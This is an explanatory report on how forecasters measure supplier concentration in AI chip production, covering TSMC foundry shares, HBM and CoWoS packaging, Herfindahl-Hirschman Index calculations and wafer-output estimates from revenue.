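# Measuring supplier concentration in advanced chip production for AI compute forecasts

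## How AI chips are made and why forecasters count their suppliers

Developers train large AI models by running an enormous number of simple calculations in parallel on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators. "Compute" usually means the capacity of these processors. Governments, AI companies and researchers want to know how much compute the world will have in a few years because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress.

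Only a few firms can make the parts for AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the processors. Two Korean companies and one American company make the special memory that sits beside them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. Economists call this supplier concentration and measure it by estimating each firm's share of output or capacity. Forecasters use those shares to predict compute, sometimes as explicit numbers and sometimes only by assuming that a supplier will still be there.

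### One accelerator, from design to server

Nvidia designs Blackwell, the graphics processing unit (GPU) that made up most of its AI sales by mid-2025, but owns no factory that could make it. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "fabless" strategy of contracting out wafer fabrication, packaging, assembly and testing, mostly to firms in Asia. The other large American designers, AMD, Google and Amazon, work in much the same way, sometimes with one more firm in between. Google designs the architecture of its accelerator, the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data. Analysts counting Google's chips therefore have to start from Broadcom's earnings.

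The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia lists TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, and TSMC makes Blackwell. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and builds up transistors and wiring on it in layers. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists the main operations as depositing a film of material, coating it with a light-sensitive resist, lithography, etching and ionization, followed by packaging. The foundry repeats the operations before packaging many times. The whole sequence takes about 5,000 steps in a modern factory, according to Anton Shilov's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* in Tom's Hardware.

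Lithography prints the chip's pattern onto the wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern, optics shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly to print another copy. The most intricate layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the remaining layers. Makers of leading-edge memory also use EUV, so a forecaster may find that an accelerator depends on ASML for both its processor and its memory.

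Foundries sort their technology into generations called process nodes, labelled "5 nm", "3 nm" and so on. These labels are names rather than measurements. The ASML machines that print the 3 nm node have a resolution of 13 nm, and Blackwell's "4 nm" process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. Newer nodes do fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Advanced logic means processor wafers made at 5 nm-class nodes or newer, though some analysts include 7 nm, which changes the shares they report.

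Most of TSMC's production is in Taiwan. TSMC's *Fab capacity* lists six large 300 mm factories there and one each in Arizona, Japan and Nanjing, China. Including its smaller plants, TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2025, most of it at nodes too old for AI accelerators. The Arizona factory makes advanced logic and now produces Blackwell wafers in volume.

The copies printed on a wafer are called dies. A die can be at most about 850 mm², and Blackwell uses two dies of nearly that size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so it can hold at most 83 dies of 850 mm², and fewer in practice because rectangular dies can't completely fill a round wafer.

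Yield is the fraction of dies that work or, at a later stage, the fraction of finished packages that do. If defects fall at random and equally densely over the wafer, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. If *D* were 0.1 per square centimetre (a number chosen only for illustration), 51% of 665 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 67% of 400 mm² dies. The Chinese company Huawei moved from roughly the larger size to roughly the smaller between its 2025 and 2026 accelerators, and Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, thinks yield was the likely reason.

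A processor sits idle when it can't fetch data fast enough, so nearly every leading accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected to the processor through a very wide interface. A Blackwell holds eight stacks. SK hynix makes HBM at Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea, and Samsung at Pyeongtaek and Cheonan, according to Financial News (2026). Micron, the American supplier, makes it in Taiwan and Japan. As of mid-2026, nobody made or packaged HBM in the United States.

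Packaging then joins processor and memory. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make connections that dense, so CoWoS capacity is a separate chokepoint, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging mistakes are expensive because good dies and memory may have to be scrapped along with the failed package.

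All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is in Taiwan, so a Blackwell die made in Arizona travels about 7,000 miles across the Pacific to be packaged into a usable chip, as Luke James notes in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The packaging firm Amkor plans to begin production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC intends to have CoWoS running there before 2029. Until then, moving wafer production to America leaves the packaging step in Taiwan.

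Contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet handle the last stages of assembly and testing. Blackwell most often reaches data centres as a rack that combines 72 GPUs with processors and networking. Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Texas for this work, and those plants will depend on GPUs packaged in Taiwan.

Turning a finished wafer into a chip ready for sale also takes time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it up, then about eight more for packaging, final assembly and testing. A chip that Nvidia sells at the end of June therefore contains silicon that TSMC finished in about the middle of April, so a quarter's chip sales and the same quarter's wafer output cover different batches.

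China has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei designs accelerators, the foundry SMIC makes the processor dies without EUV machines, and the memory company CXMT is beginning to produce HBM.

### Adding unlike chips together

Forecasters measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips, because one chip may do several times the work of another. They calculate a chip's H100e by dividing its rated processing power by that of the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022.

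A common rating, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, has a peak of 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so it scores 54,000 and counts as 3.4 H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so it scores 8,000 and counts as about 0.5 H100e. Roughly seven Ascend 950s would match one B300 on this scale.

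H100e compares chips only by rated speed. Epoch AI notes that it leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, which all affect how much of that speed a user gets. Definitions also vary slightly, with some totals using peak speed on 8-bit numbers instead of total processing performance. Even so, nearly every public estimate uses H100e, and it is a reasonable unit for training, where raw arithmetic matters most.

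### What a compute forecast projects

A compute stock is the working capacity installed at a given date, and a flow is the capacity added over a period, such as a year. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the year's flow, minus the capacity owners retire or lose to failure.

The stock of working AI chips is easy to confuse with the rate of production because public data mostly measure accumulated sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that total worldwide sales have passed 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This somewhat overstates the stock, since a chip probably lasts between three and six years. The error is small while sales grow fast, because most of the chips ever sold are then recent, but it would grow every year if sales stopped.

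A factory adds to the flow of new chips. A chip already in a data centre keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it, until it breaks or becomes too costly to run.

A compute forecast projects the stock and the flow, and then the part of the stock that can go to training. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made these projections in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It projected that the world's stock would reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, that each of the two or three largest AI developers would use 15 to 20% of it, and that the leading developer would put about a fifth of its share into training runs. That gives the leading developer 3 to 4 million H100e for training.

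The last factor depends heavily on what counts as training. Dean's leading company also spends 20% of its compute on generating training data and 35% on research experiments. Counting those as well brings the answer to between 11 and 15 million. Two forecasters who agree about every factory could therefore still differ by a factor of nearly four because they define training differently.

### Money and parts

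Analysts can work out the flow of chips in two ways. The first is to estimate past sales by dividing a chip designer's revenue by an average price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare direct check on this method in late 2025, when he said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. He also put Blackwell shipments at 3 million. Both figures exclude China. Epoch AI had used its revenue model to estimate 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period, about 15% too few. That is decent accuracy for an outsider's estimate, though Nvidia's disclosures are the most informative of any chip designer's.

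The same division works for future years, with planned spending in place of revenue. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it, $56 billion, would go to AI servers and that an H100e would cost about $23,000, which gives 2.4 million H100e.

That calculation includes no suppliers. It accounts for supply only through the price, and forecasters who use that price are assuming that TSMC and the memory makers deliver roughly what their customers want. This assumption causes little error in a normal year. If a large supplier stopped delivering, Microsoft could still have its $56 billion, but forecasters could not use the old price to work out how many chips the money could buy.

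The second way starts from parts. The forecaster estimates how many advanced wafers, how much HBM and how much CoWoS packaging capacity the industry will have, then works out how many accelerators each could support. The smallest of the three numbers limits production. If there are wafers for 10 million chips, packaging for 7 million and memory for 6 million, the industry can finish only 6 million. The limiting input changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then HBM.

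This second kind of forecast uses supplier data in several ways. A supplier's accounts are often the only evidence of an industry's total output. For example, if TSMC makes 900,000 wafers of some kind and has 90% of the market, the world makes a million. Forecasters then base their growth rate on the supplier's building plans. To estimate the effect of a war or an export ban, the obvious method is to subtract the supplier's share from the total.

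Subtracting non-AI uses from total supply is hard, partly because AI's share varies so much from one input to another. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, computers and other products whose makers compete with AI companies for the same factories.

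In practice, forecasters mix the two methods. Dean built the world total from parts and divided the chips among companies largely by their spending. In a forecast of that kind, the loss of a supplier can change the world total without changing each company's share, so a reader has to check which step produced a given number.

Analysts often put TSMC's share of advanced logic capacity at roughly 90%. Because every AI chip needs this capacity, a quick way to estimate the effect of losing TSMC is to multiply the forecast of future compute by 0.1. Whether that estimate is reliable depends on what the 90% is a share of, whether the forecast includes chips already running, and what the remaining suppliers and their customers could do in the following years.

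## Choosing what the share is a share of

The claim that TSMC has "roughly 90%" of advanced logic capacity depends on choices analysts make before they collect any data. They decide which market to measure, whether to count revenue, wafers, capacity or compute, whether to assign the share to a firm or a country, and what total to divide by. Depending on these choices, accurate data can put TSMC's share anywhere from 38% to nearly 100%.

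### Who counts as a foundry

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, ranks the ten largest foundries by revenue every quarter, and news reports often quote its market-share figures. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gave TSMC 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. UMC of Taiwan had 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2%.

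TSMC earned nearly $40.2 billion that quarter, and the top ten foundries together earned $53.49 billion. TSMC's share of the top ten's revenue was 75%, but TrendForce gives its share as 72.5% because the denominator also includes foundries too small for the list. Dividing $40.2 billion by 0.725 gives a whole market of about $55.4 billion, which also fits the other four shares. The small foundries therefore earned about $2 billion between them.

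The definition of a foundry makes a bigger difference. A pure-play foundry, such as TSMC, makes only other companies' chips. Samsung and Intel also make chips they design themselves, so they are called integrated device manufacturers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) described the 72.5% as a share of the "pure-play" business, although TrendForce's list includes Samsung in second place. Excluding Samsung would raise TSMC's share to 77%.

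Analysts also disagree about whether to count work that a company does for itself. TrendForce says its Samsung figure excludes System LSI, Samsung's chip-design arm. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* includes foundry work for Samsung's own logic chips. That probably explains why Counterpoint put Samsung's share at 6.9% in the quarter when TrendForce put it at 5.9%. The two firms nearly agree on TSMC, which Counterpoint put at 73% that quarter. By the third quarter, TSMC had reached 75%, according to Counterpoint's *Q3 2026 Highlights*.

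Intel barely appears in TrendForce's foundry rankings. It entered the top ten in ninth place in the third quarter of 2023 and dropped out a quarter later, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Surpasses 60% Market Share... Gap Widens with Samsung Electronics*. It was still missing two years later, when a share of 0.8% was enough for tenth place, according to LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. Yet index.vn's *TSMC CEO Intel Foundry is a formidable rival in semiconductor manufacturing* ranks Intel Foundry second globally by revenue for the last quarter of 2025. Both rankings can be right only if the one in index.vn includes the chips Intel makes for itself and TrendForce's excludes them.

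Much of that in-house work is advanced logic. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC released its first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). If Intel's in-house production were worth $4.5 billion a quarter at foundry prices (an illustrative figure), adding it would lower TSMC's share from 72.5% to 67%. An estimate of who makes this year's AI chips can reasonably leave out Intel's factories, because they are busy with Intel's own processors, but an estimate of what the world could still build after losing TSMC has to include them.

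Counterpoint also measures a much wider market, called "Foundry 2.0". *Global Foundry 2.0 Market Climb to a Record 320 Billion in Revenues* defines it as pure-play foundries, integrated manufacturers of non-memory chips, packaging and testing firms, and photomask suppliers. TSMC had 38% of this market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025*. For the first quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) put the total at $86 billion. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $35.86 billion, or 42% of Counterpoint's market and 72% of TrendForce's narrower one.

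TSMC's 38% share of the Foundry 2.0 total in 2025 is consistent with the 68 to 72% in Counterpoint's narrower table for the same year. Pure-play foundries earned 54% of the Foundry 2.0 total, so TSMC had about 70% of the pure-play part. The research firm IDC uses nearly the same wide definition, and Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, places Intel among the integrated manufacturers. The wide market is a poor choice for AI forecasts because it includes makers of car and power chips whose factories can't produce accelerators.

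At the other extreme, an analyst can count only AI chips. *TSMC*, a 2025 opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, puts TSMC's share of the logic chips in AI data centres at "essentially 100%". That is about right for chips from American designers, but it leaves out Huawei, whose processor dies come from SMIC.

The same article quotes Counterpoint's shares for the last quarter of 2024 as 67% for TSMC and 11% for Samsung. Counterpoint's own table now gives 69% and 8%. Counterpoint has either revised its estimates or changed a definition, so anyone plotting a trend should take every quarter from the same edition of the table.

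### Revenue, wafers or compute

Analysts like to measure share by revenue because companies publish it. TSMC reported revenue of $35.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which matches TrendForce's figure, so TrendForce is counting all of the company's revenue. TSMC's 72.5% share therefore includes packaging as well as wafers, and covers chips for phones, cars and AI.

Revenue also changes with prices. If TSMC had charged 10% more in the second quarter of 2026 and sold the same wafers, its share would have been 74.4% instead of 72.5%. Foundry prices rose during 2026, so part of TSMC's recent gain in share may come from higher prices rather than more chips.

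Counting wafers removes the effect of prices but treats a wafer of simple controllers as equal to a wafer of AI processors. Treating them equally is fine within one narrow class of chips but misleading across the whole industry. Capacity also differs from output because it includes idle machines. In a slump, a foundry can keep its share of capacity while its share of output falls.

Forecasters eventually need a foundry's share of compute, which can be far from its share of chips. Suppose one foundry makes 10% of AI chips, all of them Huawei's Ascend 950, and another makes the other 90%, all of them Nvidia's B300. The first foundry supplies only 1.6% of the compute, because a B300 has almost seven times the rated processing power of an Ascend 950. A forecaster who used the share of chips would overstate how much compute the first foundry could contribute if the second one stopped production.

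### Where the 92% came from

Articles about Taiwan often say that it makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The figure seems to come from an April 2021 report by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. In it, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) used a database of chip factories to work out where the world's manufacturing capacity was located in 2019. They put 92% of the capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea.

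The original figure is therefore a share of installed capacity, by factory location, seven years ago. People often wrongly use it as a share of chips produced or as TSMC's own share.

The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. Logic below 10 nm was only 2% of all chipmaking capacity in 2019. Logic from 10 to 22 nm was 8%, and the United States had 43% of that class, compared with Taiwan's 28%. Weighting the two classes by size gives Taiwan about 41% of all logic capacity at 22 nm or below and the United States about 34%. Much of the American capacity was presumably Intel's. Varas and colleagues are inconsistent about the boundary, since elsewhere they name Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the three firms able to make logic at "10 nanometers or below".

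*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), which has newer estimates from BCG and the association, gave Taiwan 69% of logic capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea 31%. Some of the fall in Taiwan's share from 2019 may come from a change in method, because the 2024 edition left out research lines and plants with a capacity below 5,000 wafers a month. But so little of this capacity existed in 2019 that a few new or upgraded Korean plants could have changed the shares substantially. For 2032, the 2024 edition forecast 47% for Taiwan, 28% for the United States and 9% for South Korea.

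The older figure is still in use. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives the 92% without a node or a source. Its article dates the figure to "two years ago" and also discusses results for 2024, so the figure would date from 2022 or later. The newer estimate for 2022 is 69%. A survey of AI supply chains by the economist Piyush Akimitsu, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in August 2026, lists "92% (Taiwan)" for leading-edge logic in a table of what it calls 2025 market figures, and credits a 2021 report from Georgetown University.

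When a share is large, a small change in it greatly changes the remainder. Without Taiwan, 8% of capacity would remain under the 2021 estimate and 31% under the 2024 estimate. A forecaster who simply scaled compute by the remaining share would get nearly four times as much from the 2024 estimate, even though both estimates have the same publishers and node cut-off.

| What the analyst counts | Period | Whose share | Share | Remainder |
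|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of all foundries (TrendForce) | Q2 2026 | TSMC | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Revenue in Foundry 2.0 (Counterpoint Research) | Q1 2026 | TSMC | 42% | 58% |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm (Varas and colleagues) | 2019 | Taiwan | 92% | 8% |
| Logic capacity at 22 nm or below (calculated from Varas and colleagues) | 2019 | Taiwan | 41% | 59% |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm (Varadarajan and colleagues) | 2022 | Taiwan | 69% | 31% |
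| Logic capacity below 10 nm, forecast (Varadarajan and colleagues) | 2032 | Taiwan | 47% | 53% |

A forecaster of AI compute would most like to know the share of current capacity at 5 nm-class nodes or newer, which none of these rows measures. The 10 nm cut-off also includes 7 nm lines, which are too old for the newest accelerators. TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nm-class nodes or newer may well be close to 90%, but neither the 92% nor the 72.5% is evidence of that.

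### Firms and countries

TSMC's share and Taiwan's share are different measures, because TSMC also makes advanced logic in Arizona and other companies have factories in Taiwan. Varas and colleagues assigned chip design and equipment to the country where a company has its headquarters, and manufacturing to the country where the factory is.

Production can be counted by plant location or by company headquarters, depending on the purpose. An earthquake or a blockade stops the factories in a place, whoever owns them. An export ban usually works through the government with authority over a company or its technology, so headquarters can matter more than plant location. Micron is headquartered in the United States but makes its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. A forecaster modeling a blockade of Taiwan would have to count part of Micron's output as Taiwanese.

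Measured concentration can depend heavily on what the shares are shares of. Akimitsu measures the concentration of frontier AI models both by developer and by the developer's country. On a scale of up to 10,000, the score by developer stays near 500, while the score by country reached 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 country score is based on only 23 models, but the country score was already 2,977 in 2023. The two measures differ because there are many competing developers, but most are in the United States or China.

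### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

That scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which turns a list of market shares into one number. The formula is

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of supplier *i* as a fraction of the market. With shares in per cent, an analyst can simply add up their squares. TrendForce's five largest foundries give

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,350.

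TSMC contributes 5,256 of those points, or 98%. The other 9.1% of the market hardly affects the total, because it would add 83 points if one firm held all of it and almost none if hundreds of firms shared it.

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, an interpretation Akimitsu credits to the economist M. A. Adelman. For the foundries, that number is 1.9. Foundry revenue was much less concentrated at the end of 2023, when TSMC had 61.2% and Samsung 11.3%. The five largest shares then gave an index of about 3,960, or 2.5 equal-sized firms.

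The index, like the shares, depends on how the market is defined. TSMC's 38% share of Foundry 2.0 in 2025 adds only 1,444 points to the index, while country shares of logic capacity below 10 nm give an index of about 8,530 for 2019 and 5,720 for 2022. An analyst could therefore report that concentration in chipmaking had risen or fallen just by using foundry revenue for some years and factory locations for others.

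Akimitsu's aim is to put the whole AI supply chain on this one scale:

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Concentration rises towards the machines and materials at the start of the chain. It is highest where antitrust agencies have the least power to reduce it. They can't, for example, order a second company to start making EUV machines. The paper has no concentration score for leading-edge logic because Akimitsu had only Taiwan's 92% share and no list of firms.

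To calculate the scores, Akimitsu squares the share of each supplier that a source names, but not the combined share of the small suppliers that the source groups together, which assumes that each of them is tiny. The denominator for each share is the market total that the source publishes, or the sum of the listed suppliers if that is larger. If a later edition of the mineral statistics revises a number, Akimitsu uses the revised number.

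The packaging score of 8,100 follows the first convention. It is the square of TSMC's 90% share and adds nothing for the other 10%. If a single rival held that 10%, the index would be 8,200. Memory has three suppliers and the leader holds 57%, so an index of 4,174 means the other two hold about 22% and 21%.

Akimitsu calls these values lower bounds, but that is true only if the shares are right. Squaring magnifies an error in a large share. If TSMC had 85% of advanced packaging instead of 90%, its part of the index would be 7,225 instead of 8,100, a difference almost nine times as large as the most the missing 10% could add. The packaging share is a TrendForce estimate and the memory share comes from Counterpoint, and neither is an audited count.

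Akimitsu gives every figure one of four confidence tiers to make such differences visible. A "measured" value comes from a primary count or an official statistic, and a "derived" value is calculated from measured parts. A "modeled" value is a documented estimate with stated assumptions. A "proxy" stands in for something the analyst couldn't observe, such as the cloud companies' revenue that Akimitsu uses in place of their installed computing capacity. By the same standard, TSMC's share of foundry revenue is a proxy for its share of advanced capacity, even if TrendForce measures the revenue precisely.

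A high score doesn't show how much harm a supplier's failure would do, either. Akimitsu separates the effect of a higher price from the effect of losing the input altogether. A small price rise increases a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only about 0.1%. If nobody can supply the input or replace it, the chip can't be made. Varas and colleagues estimated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost the foundries $42 billion in revenue and the makers of electronic devices $490 billion.

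### What the index can tell a forecaster

Suppose each supplier of one input has the same probability *p* of stopping for a year, and their failures are independent. If supplier *i* stops, the world loses the share sᵢ. The expected loss is

p × (s₁ + s₂ + …) = p

because the shares add up to one. Concentration makes no difference to it. With *p* at 5%, a forecaster should expect to lose 5% of supply from a monopoly and 5% from ten equal firms.

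Concentration does affect how widely the possible losses spread around that average. Their variance is

p(1 − p) × Σ sᵢ²

and the last part is the HHI divided by 10,000. With *p* still at 5%, ten equal suppliers give a standard deviation of 6.9% of supply. TrendForce's foundry shares give about 16%, and a monopoly gives 22%.

The chance of a very large loss differs far more. The other foundries together have only 27.5% of the market, so the world can lose more than half of foundry revenue only if TSMC stops. On these assumptions, that happens in one year out of 20. With ten equal suppliers, at least six would have to stop in the same year, and the probability of that is about three in a million.

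The HHI is therefore of little use for a central forecast and more useful for estimating the range around it. Even there, the individual shares are better if the forecaster has them. TSMC's failure would remove 72.5% of the market and any other firm's would remove at most 5.9%, whereas treating the market as 1.9 equal firms, as the HHI does, implies a loss of about half whichever firm fails.

Equal probabilities are also a strong assumption. If TSMC had a 5% chance of stopping and every other foundry a 1% chance, the expected loss would be 3.9%. If those two probabilities were swapped, it would be 2.1%. The HHI is the same in both cases because it does not depend on which supplier is more likely to stop.

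A second complication is that an accelerator needs several inputs at once. Suppose processors, memory and packaging each come from a single supplier, and each supplier has an independent 5% chance of stopping in a given year. Production continues only if all three keep working, so expected output is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86% of normal. If each input instead came from very many small suppliers, about 5% of each input's suppliers would stop in a typical year, and output would be about 95% of normal. Concentration therefore raises the expected loss when production needs several inputs, even though it leaves the expected loss unchanged when there is only one.

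Suppliers in the same place can also fail together. In September 1999, as Varas and colleagues recount, an earthquake cut the power to Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park and closed it for six days. If every pair of suppliers has a correlation ρ between their failures, the variance becomes

p(1 − p) × [H + ρ(1 − H)]

where H is the HHI divided by 10,000. When ρ is zero this is the earlier formula. When ρ is one, H drops out, and ten equal suppliers are exactly as risky as a monopoly. Ten factories that depend on the same port or power grid may be close to that case.

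The location's share is then more informative than any firm's. SK hynix has about 57% of the high-bandwidth memory market, and Samsung has 21 or 22%. Both make this memory in South Korea, so an event that stopped production across the country would remove nearly 80% of supply. The score of 4,174 doesn't reflect this risk because it counts the two firms as separate suppliers.

The area measured should match the area the event would disrupt. A local power failure might stop only one Korean site, while a blockade of Taiwan could cut off every factory on the island. For the blockade, the right measure is Taiwan's share of capacity, which includes other companies' plants there and excludes TSMC's factory in Arizona.

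When a chip needs two inputs, making them in different places can increase the risk to supply. If wafers and packaging both come from Taiwan and an event there has a 5% chance of stopping both, expected output is 95% of normal. If all wafer production moves to Arizona, which has its own independent 5% risk, and packaging stays in Taiwan, expected output falls to about 90%, because an event in either place can now stop production of the finished chip.

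## Estimating output of wafers, memory and packaging

TSMC publishes each process node's share of its wafer revenue, but not how many wafers it sells at each node. Memory companies report their revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only occasionally, and TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity. Analysts have to infer all three from other numbers.

The most detailed public attempt to estimate this output is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset covering every quarter of 2024 and 2025. To estimate supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a wafer price, divides a memory company's HBM revenue by its market share, and interpolates linearly between the year-end packaging capacities that industry analysts report.

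The wafer figure is output, because TSMC's revenue comes from wafers it has finished and shipped, while the packaging figure is capacity and the memory figure is in dollars. A forecaster who wants to know which input limits chip production has to convert all three into chips first. Even then, the packaging figure will overstate output in any quarter when the lines were not full.

### Dividing revenue by a wafer price

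In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3 nm node accounted for $8.01 billion, or 28%, of the company's wafer revenue, and its 5 nm node accounted for $10.08 billion. The 5 nm line also includes 4 nm chips such as Blackwell and AMD's Instinct MI300 series, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, which vary with the customer, the size of the order and the version of the process. Epoch AI uses a central estimate for each node, with a low and a high value that each leave a 5% chance of the true price lying beyond them:

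| Node | Central price | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000–19,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000–20,000 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000–22,000 |

At $17,500 a wafer, $10.08 billion pays for 576,000 wafers. (Epoch AI applies the 5 nm price to the whole line. At the 4 nm price the count would be 545,000.) Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, and 576,000 divided by 0.9 gives 640,000 wafers worldwide. Changing the price and the share within Epoch AI's ranges gives these world totals, in thousands of wafers:

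| Price per wafer | TSMC has 85% | TSMC has 90% | TSMC has 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 741 | 700 | 663 |
| $17,500 | 678 | 640 | 606 |
| $19,000 | 624 | 589 | 558 |

The extremes are about 560,000 and 740,000 wafers, but the result would reach either one only if the price and the share were both at the edge of their ranges. If the two errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the probability, the 90% range for the result is roughly 580,000 to 710,000. Epoch AI combines uncertain inputs by simulation, drawing them at random 10,000 times and reporting the range that holds the middle 90% of the results.

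Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly ones. That is right for timing errors, such as counting an April wafer in March, because they mostly cancel over the year. But if TSMC's real average price is 5% above the assumed one, the count is about 5% too high in every quarter and so for the whole year.

Epoch AI compared its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments with those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which were 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 wafers for the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were higher in every quarter, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. Epoch AI thinks this may be because it used a fixed price, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and process versions. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's counts gives average prices between $20,800 and $22,700 per wafer, which are above Epoch AI's range in two of the four quarters.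 Epoch AI's central price for 3 nm is therefore probably a little low.

The two outside estimates agree fairly well, but the comparison covers only 3 nm, so the larger 5 nm count has no such check. SemiAnalysis may also have started from TSMC's published revenue. If so, the agreement shows that the two firms assume similar prices, which is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent wafer counts.

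### An assumed share

Epoch AI took its 90% figure for TSMC's share of wafers from other analysts, warned that it may include 7 nm capacity, and gave it a range of 85 to 95%. Dividing TSMC's 576,000 wafers by the world's 640,000 gives 90% because Epoch AI used that share as an input, so the dataset is not evidence for it.

Moving TSMC's share to either end of its range changes the estimated world total by only about 6%, but it changes the estimate for the other foundries much more. TSMC made about 976,000 wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025. If that was 95% of the total, the other foundries made 51,000. At 90% they made 108,000, and at 85% they made 172,000. A forecast of what the world could still produce without TSMC would rely on the least certain number in the model.

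### Repeating the calculation for the third quarter of 2026

TSMC's newer results allow the same calculation for 2026. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, with 8% of wafer revenue from the new 2 nm node, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm. Such reports usually highlight the 79% share from "advanced" nodes, which by TSMC's definition include 7 nm. The share from nodes at 5 nm or newer is 69%.

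The node percentages are shares of wafer revenue, but the $46.72 billion in total third-quarter revenue also includes packaging and other services. TSMC's *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) put wafers at 84.5% of revenue in the second quarter. If that share held, wafer revenue in the third quarter was $39.5 billion. Applying the node percentages to total revenue would inflate every count by 18%.

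Epoch AI's central prices for 3 nm and 5 nm, with an illustrative $30,000 for 2 nm, then give:

| Node | Revenue | Price per wafer | TSMC wafers | Change from Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | $3.2 billion | $30,000 | 105,000 | new |
| 3 nm | $13.0 billion | $20,000 | 652,000 | +63% |
| 5 nm | $11.1 billion | $17,500 | 632,000 | +10% |

If TSMC still has 90% of capacity, the world made about 1.54 million advanced wafers in the quarter.

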